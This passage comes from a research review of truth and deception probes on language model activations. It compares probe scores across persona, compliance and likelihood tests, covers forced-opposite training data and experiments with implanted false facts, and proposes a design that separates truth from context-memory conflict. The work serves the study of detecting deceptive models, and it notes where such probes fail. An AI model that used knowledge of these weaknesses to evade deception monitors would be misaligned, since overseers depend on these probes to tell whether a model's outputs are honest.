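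| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Did you lie?", Gemma 4 | 1.000 | 0.171 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The plain-facts probe matters most here because it is the closest to an ordinary truth probe. It scores 0.982 on the likelihood test, so it nearly always scores the true answer above the false one, even when the model assigns the true answer a low probability. On the compliance test, where truth and compliance are exact opposites, it scores 0.070, so its outputs predict compliance with an AUROC of 0.930, even though its training statements contain no instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that models link dishonesty with rule-breaking because developers train them to be honest.

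The 0.982 result may not show that the probe detects truth. In the paper's example of the likelihood test, each question comes with a line stating the correct answer ("Factual assessment: Yes"). A probe would do well if it only checked whether the answer agrees with that line, without using any information about prime numbers stored in the model.

On Llama, seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.4 on compliance. The exception, built from the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on persona belief. So each probe failed at least one test. A probe that fails the bracket test can still work under a persona. The DolusChat probe had the lowest compliance score, 0.032, but scored 0.901 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

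Results also vary widely between models. The plain-facts probe was trained on the same statements in every model, but on persona belief it scored 0.621 in Llama, 0.906 in Gemma 3 and 0.001 in Gemma 4. On compliance it scored 0.070 in Llama, 0.050 in Gemma 3 and 0.514 in Gemma 4. Anyone who trains a truth probe on a new model would therefore have to run the tests again.

### Forced-opposite questions

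Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe, starting from the chat version of the plain-facts probe and adding *forced-opposite* questions. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both answers, with "Yes" labelled true although it breaks the instruction. Of the probability that the model assigns to the two answers, more than 99% goes to the false one that follows the instruction, so the true answer in these examples is both non-compliant and unlikely. This is a form of mixed fitting, the remedy that Jayabahu used in the deception game.

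They also tested what each change contributed, starting from the plain-facts probe on Llama:

| Version of the probe | Both answers after the persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Same, read at the token that ends the model's turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Same, with training statements in chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Same, with forced-opposite questions | 0.975 | 1.000 |

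Most of the improvement under the persona comes from reading a different token. The forced-opposite questions add another nine points under the persona and account for nearly all of the improvement on compliance.

The perfect scores on the three tests are limited evidence because truth already conflicts with two of the three rival signals in the training data. The scores still show some transfer, since the training data contain no arithmetic or brackets. The persona results are better evidence because the personas are much less like the training data. When both answers followed the persona prompt, the new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4, though DolusChat scored higher on Gemma 3, at 0.934. Fictional characters were the hardest. For a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books, the new probe scored 0.892 on Llama but only 0.693 on Gemma 3.

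### Passing every test and still failing

On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance. Someone who ran only those three tests would conclude that it follows truth, but it scored 0.171 when both answers came after the persona prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounders to find. The probe reads the model's own yes or no to "Did you lie?", which is one plausible explanation for its results. A conspiracy theorist who has just said that the Moon landing was real might well answer yes. The Nora prompt only describes a private opinion, so the model may answer the question as itself. If this explanation is right, the probe tracks what the current character would call a lie. Comparing the probe's scores with the model's actual yes-or-no replies would easily check this.

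### The test that is missing

None of these tests sets truth directly against context-memory conflict. A probe that detected only a conflict between the prompt and memory would score 0.5, as it would with two statements under one passage, so it would neither pass nor clearly fail.

The data also contain no wrong memories, because von Klinski and colleagues dropped the questions that the assistant got wrong. In the remaining data, an answer is true exactly when it agrees with the model's memory. Their probe could therefore score 0.976 by following either the facts or the model's memory, and a probe that follows memory would reject the correct producer of *The Cardinal*.

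Studies that classify passages have a related problem. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports that classifiers on a model's internals distinguish correct from incorrect contexts far better than the 50% expected from guessing. But on questions the model answers correctly from memory, a classifier that detected only conflicts between context and memory would do the same.

### Truth probes on implanted facts

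The closest experiments change the model's memory and check whether the probe's output changes with it. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe at layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B on 200 general-knowledge statements. They then applied it to pairs of statements, one giving the correct answer and the other giving a false answer they had implanted in the model, such as the wrong baking temperature for cakes. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe rated the false statement true and the correct one false.

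The probe reversed in this way for most of the claims, whether they were introduced by fine-tuning the model on documents or only in the system prompt. It mostly failed to reverse for claims that contradict basic knowledge. So an ordinary truth probe largely follows the context for prompted claims. The evidence that prompted claims remain distinct from real knowledge seemed to favour memory over context, but it comes from a second, stricter test.

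For that test they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 non-implanted facts. They trained a probe at layer 15 to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the last one, and repeated this for each topic. The implanted true facts are a control, because a probe can't succeed by flagging everything that came from synthetic documents. The probe picked out most of the false claims, including the prompted ones. It missed all the fine-tuned claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before that date.

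This pattern would also appear if the probe detected conflict with the model's original training, because the claims it caught mostly contradict a lot of what the model learned earlier, while the claims it missed contradict little or nothing. The probe may also be detecting surprise. Slocum and colleagues found features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is in the probe's direction, and the synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text. They also note that a probe may separate two kinds of claim even if the model believes both. Haralambiev (2026) describes a related limit in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, which is that some probes appear to depend on an internal conflict that is absent when the model believes the false claim.

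Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, come closer to the missing test because they vary memory while a claim stands in the prompt. They didn't train a probe. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates the activations of a middle layer into the words those activations push the output towards, and counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". These are the average counts for Qwen3-8B just after it has read the claim:

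| Model | Claim in the prompt | Conflict with memory? | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | true | no | 0.007 |
| Original | false | yes | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on this false claim | false | no | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on a different false claim | false | yes | 0.324 |

The third row shows that the readout depends on the model's memory, not on whether the claim is true. The claim is false throughout, but the count drops to almost nothing once the model has learned it. The result doesn't show whether the model represents the claim as false or only as contradicting something it remembers. The word list makes this harder to decide because it includes Chinese words for "contradiction" and "refute" along with words for "false".

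A useful fifth row would test a *true* claim on the model that has learned the false version. A high count there would confirm that the readout follows memory even when memory is wrong. If the model accepted the correction and the count stayed high, that would suggest the readout detects conflict in particular.

Sutradhar and Roger also fine-tuned a model to accept whatever claim appears inside a special tag in the prompt. The count was then near zero for tagged claims, whether true (0.010) or false (0.013). The model may treat these claims as true, or it may have learned not to assess text inside the tag. The count for false statements outside the tag also fell, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the training weakened the readout in general. They got the same result with a lens fitted to each model, so a badly fitting lens doesn't explain this.

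### A proposed test

The design proposed below combines elements of published studies, none of which has run the full design. It crosses two factors, whether the model's memory is right or wrong and whether the passage is true or false, so that truth and conflict no longer coincide.

Two behavioural studies already do something like this. *HealthContradict* (2025) asks biomedical questions without a context, with a correct one and with an incorrect one. It measures how often a model keeps a wrong answer after reading a correct context, and how often it gives up a right answer after reading an incorrect one. *ClashEval* (2024) reports whether models choose their memory or the passage when only one of them is correct. Neither result shows what a truth probe follows, but both studies show how to sort the questions.

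The steps would be:

1. Ask the model each question closed-book several times. If every answer is correct, memory is right. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, memory is wrong. If the answers scatter, treat the fact as unknown.
2. Find a real document that gives the correct answer, as Kortukov and colleagues did, and leave one copy unedited.
3. Make a false copy. If memory is right or the fact is unknown, swap in another name of the same type. If memory is wrong, swap in the model's own wrong answer.
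4. Make a second true copy by replacing the answer with another name for the same thing, as in the alias substitution of Longpre and colleagues.
5. After each passage, add one of two statements, one with the correct answer and one with the false answer.
6. Train one probe only on questions where memory is right and a second probe on all the questions, then test both separately in each cell.

Without the fourth step, every false passage is edited and every true one is unedited. A detector of edits would then give the same results as a truth detector on every question where the model has an answer in memory.

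The table shows the value each signal would have at the end of the passage. "Surprisal" means in-passage surprisal, and "source" means the source of the model's answer.

| Memory | Passage | Truth | Conflict | Edit trace | Surprisal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | true, unedited | true | no | no | low | unclear |
| right | true, alias | true | no | yes | somewhat raised | unclear |
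| right | false, name swapped | false | yes | yes | high | varies |
| wrong | true, unedited | true | yes | no | fairly low | usually passage |
| wrong | true, alias | true | yes | yes | somewhat raised | usually passage |
| wrong | false, repeats the model's error | false | no | yes | could go either way | unclear |
| unknown | true, unedited | no information | no | no | fairly low | usually passage |
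| unknown | false, name swapped | no information | no | yes | usually raised | usually passage |

The truth and conflict labels agree in the rows where the model's memory is right and disagree where it is wrong. The alias rows separate truth from edits. In the two unknown rows, the model has no memory of the fact for a truth probe to detect, so if the probe's scores still separate those rows, it is detecting the edit or the surprisal. The source of the answer can vary within a single row, so researchers can test for it by comparing prompts of the same kind where the model answered Lyon with those where it answered Paris.

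If a probe responds to several signals at once, researchers can estimate the weight on each from the score gaps. The earlier example had weights on falsehood and conflict, and editing adds a third. Suppose a probe's score rises by 3 if the passage is false, by 2 if it conflicts with memory and by 1 if it is edited. The false passage, which is edited, then scores 6 points more than the unedited true one when memory is right and 2 points more when memory is wrong. Half the difference between these gaps is the weight on conflict (2), and half their sum (4) is the combined weight on falsehood and editing. The alias copy scores 1 point more than the unedited passage, so subtracting 1 leaves the weight on falsehood (3). This assumes that the effects add up and are equally strong on both kinds of question.

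The difference between the scores of the two statements after each passage gives a second measurement. Subtracting the scores mostly cancels the effects of conflict, edits and surprisal in the passage, but not the effect of each statement's own likelihood. A passage about Lyon makes the statement that Lyon is the capital more likely, so researchers should compare pairs in which the two statements are about equally likely.

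If the first probe fails where memory is wrong and the second succeeds, the activations contain the information and the first probe's training data caused its failure. If both fail, the result is ambiguous, because the model may not have the information.

### Wrong memories are scarce and often obscure

Better models get fewer questions wrong, which leaves fewer usable conflicts. On TriviaQA, Kortukov and colleagues found 2,555 for Llama 2 7B but only 1,185 for the larger Mixtral 8x7B, from the same 7,785 questions. Both models are several generations old, so a current one would presumably leave fewer. Requiring the same wrong answer in every sample shrinks the set further, because many wrong answers are guesses that change from one sample to the next.

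The remaining questions also tend to be about obscure subjects. If a probe works on questions about capitals but fails on questions about film producers, it may be failing because the facts are obscure, not because the model's memory is wrong.

Popular misconceptions can help separate truth from familiarity, since they are wrong memories about familiar subjects. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested several ways to detect correct answers on TruthfulQA. Signals based on the model's output scored between 0.44 and 0.64, because the model repeats the misconception with high confidence. Supervised probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94, so activations may contain information about the right answer even when the model gives the wrong one. But misconceptions often have a recognisable wording, so attributing this result to truth requires a text-only baseline.

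Fine-tuning is probably the better solution. Researchers could implant a false answer to a familiar question, then give the original model and the fine-tuned one the same passages. Memory would be right in one model and wrong in the other, while the topic, length and any edit traces would be identical. Surprisal would still differ, because the fine-tuned model expects the false answer.

This only works if the model has really learned the false claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers have to check this, especially for implausible claims. Fine-tuning can also change the activations in ways unrelated to the claim. A third model, fine-tuned on documents about the *true* answer, would show how much of the change in the probe's scores comes from the training itself.

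### When the model accepts the correction

When the model's memory is wrong and the passage is true, a conflict probe and a probe for what the model currently treats as true should give different results only if the model accepts the correction. Researchers therefore have to report accepted and rejected corrections separately. They could distinguish the two using the indirect tasks from Slocum and colleagues, such as estimating a quantity that depends on the new fact.

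Cases where the model rejects a true passage are rare. Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in only 0.4% (about 28) of the 7,007 conflicts that Kortukov and colleagues found in SQuAD. With 28 examples in each class, an AUROC near chance has a standard error of about 0.08, so values between roughly 0.35 and 0.65 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Kortukov and colleagues also found a way to produce more of these cases. Models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared somewhere in the document. When the researchers added that answer after the passage, under the words "Unrelated text", the share of Natural Questions conflicts in which Llama 2 7B kept its answer rose from 1.4% to 12.5%. A probe might react to the added words, so the prompts in the other cells would need a similar line.

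False passages have the same problem, because few models resist them. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models answered 2,350 questions after reading a misleading passage. They repeated the planted answer in 59.6% of cases and gave the correct one in 4.3%, or about 100 cases. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes much of the disagreement between earlier studies to the quality of the passages. Models kept their own answer 47% of the time when the passage had swapped names, but followed the passage 96% of the time when it was fluent. The cells therefore need passages of similar quality, or a difference in which source the model follows could be mistaken for a difference in truth.

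Source choice is itself also correlated with truth. In *ClashEval*, Llama 3 followed the passage 79.3% of the time when only the passage was right and 52.9% of the time when only its memory was right. With equal numbers of both cases, labeling a passage true when the model followed it and false otherwise would be right 63% of the time for Llama 3 and 79% for Claude Opus. A probe that detects only which source the model follows could therefore look like a mediocre truth probe, even on data where researchers have varied memory and truth independently.

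### Facts the model can't know

A model may not treat invented facts as neutral, which is a problem if they are used to fill the unknown cells. When Sutradhar and Roger asked Qwen3-8B whether invented things such as the mineral "orrenite" were real or fictional, it gave "real" an average probability of 0.008. A probe might therefore score a passage about orrenite as false even though the model has no memory that the passage contradicts.

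Real entities with arbitrary details avoid this problem. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses facts that are supplied in the prompt and change on every trial, so the model can't have learned them in training. A passage could similarly assign a real person to one of several meeting rooms, with a new assignment each time. Whether the passage is true then depends only on which assignments the researchers count as true, so a probe that separated "true" from "false" assignments would have to be using something in the text. Events after the model's training data ended are more realistic, but the model may assign some of them much higher probability than others, so the true and false versions would have to be about equally probable under the model.
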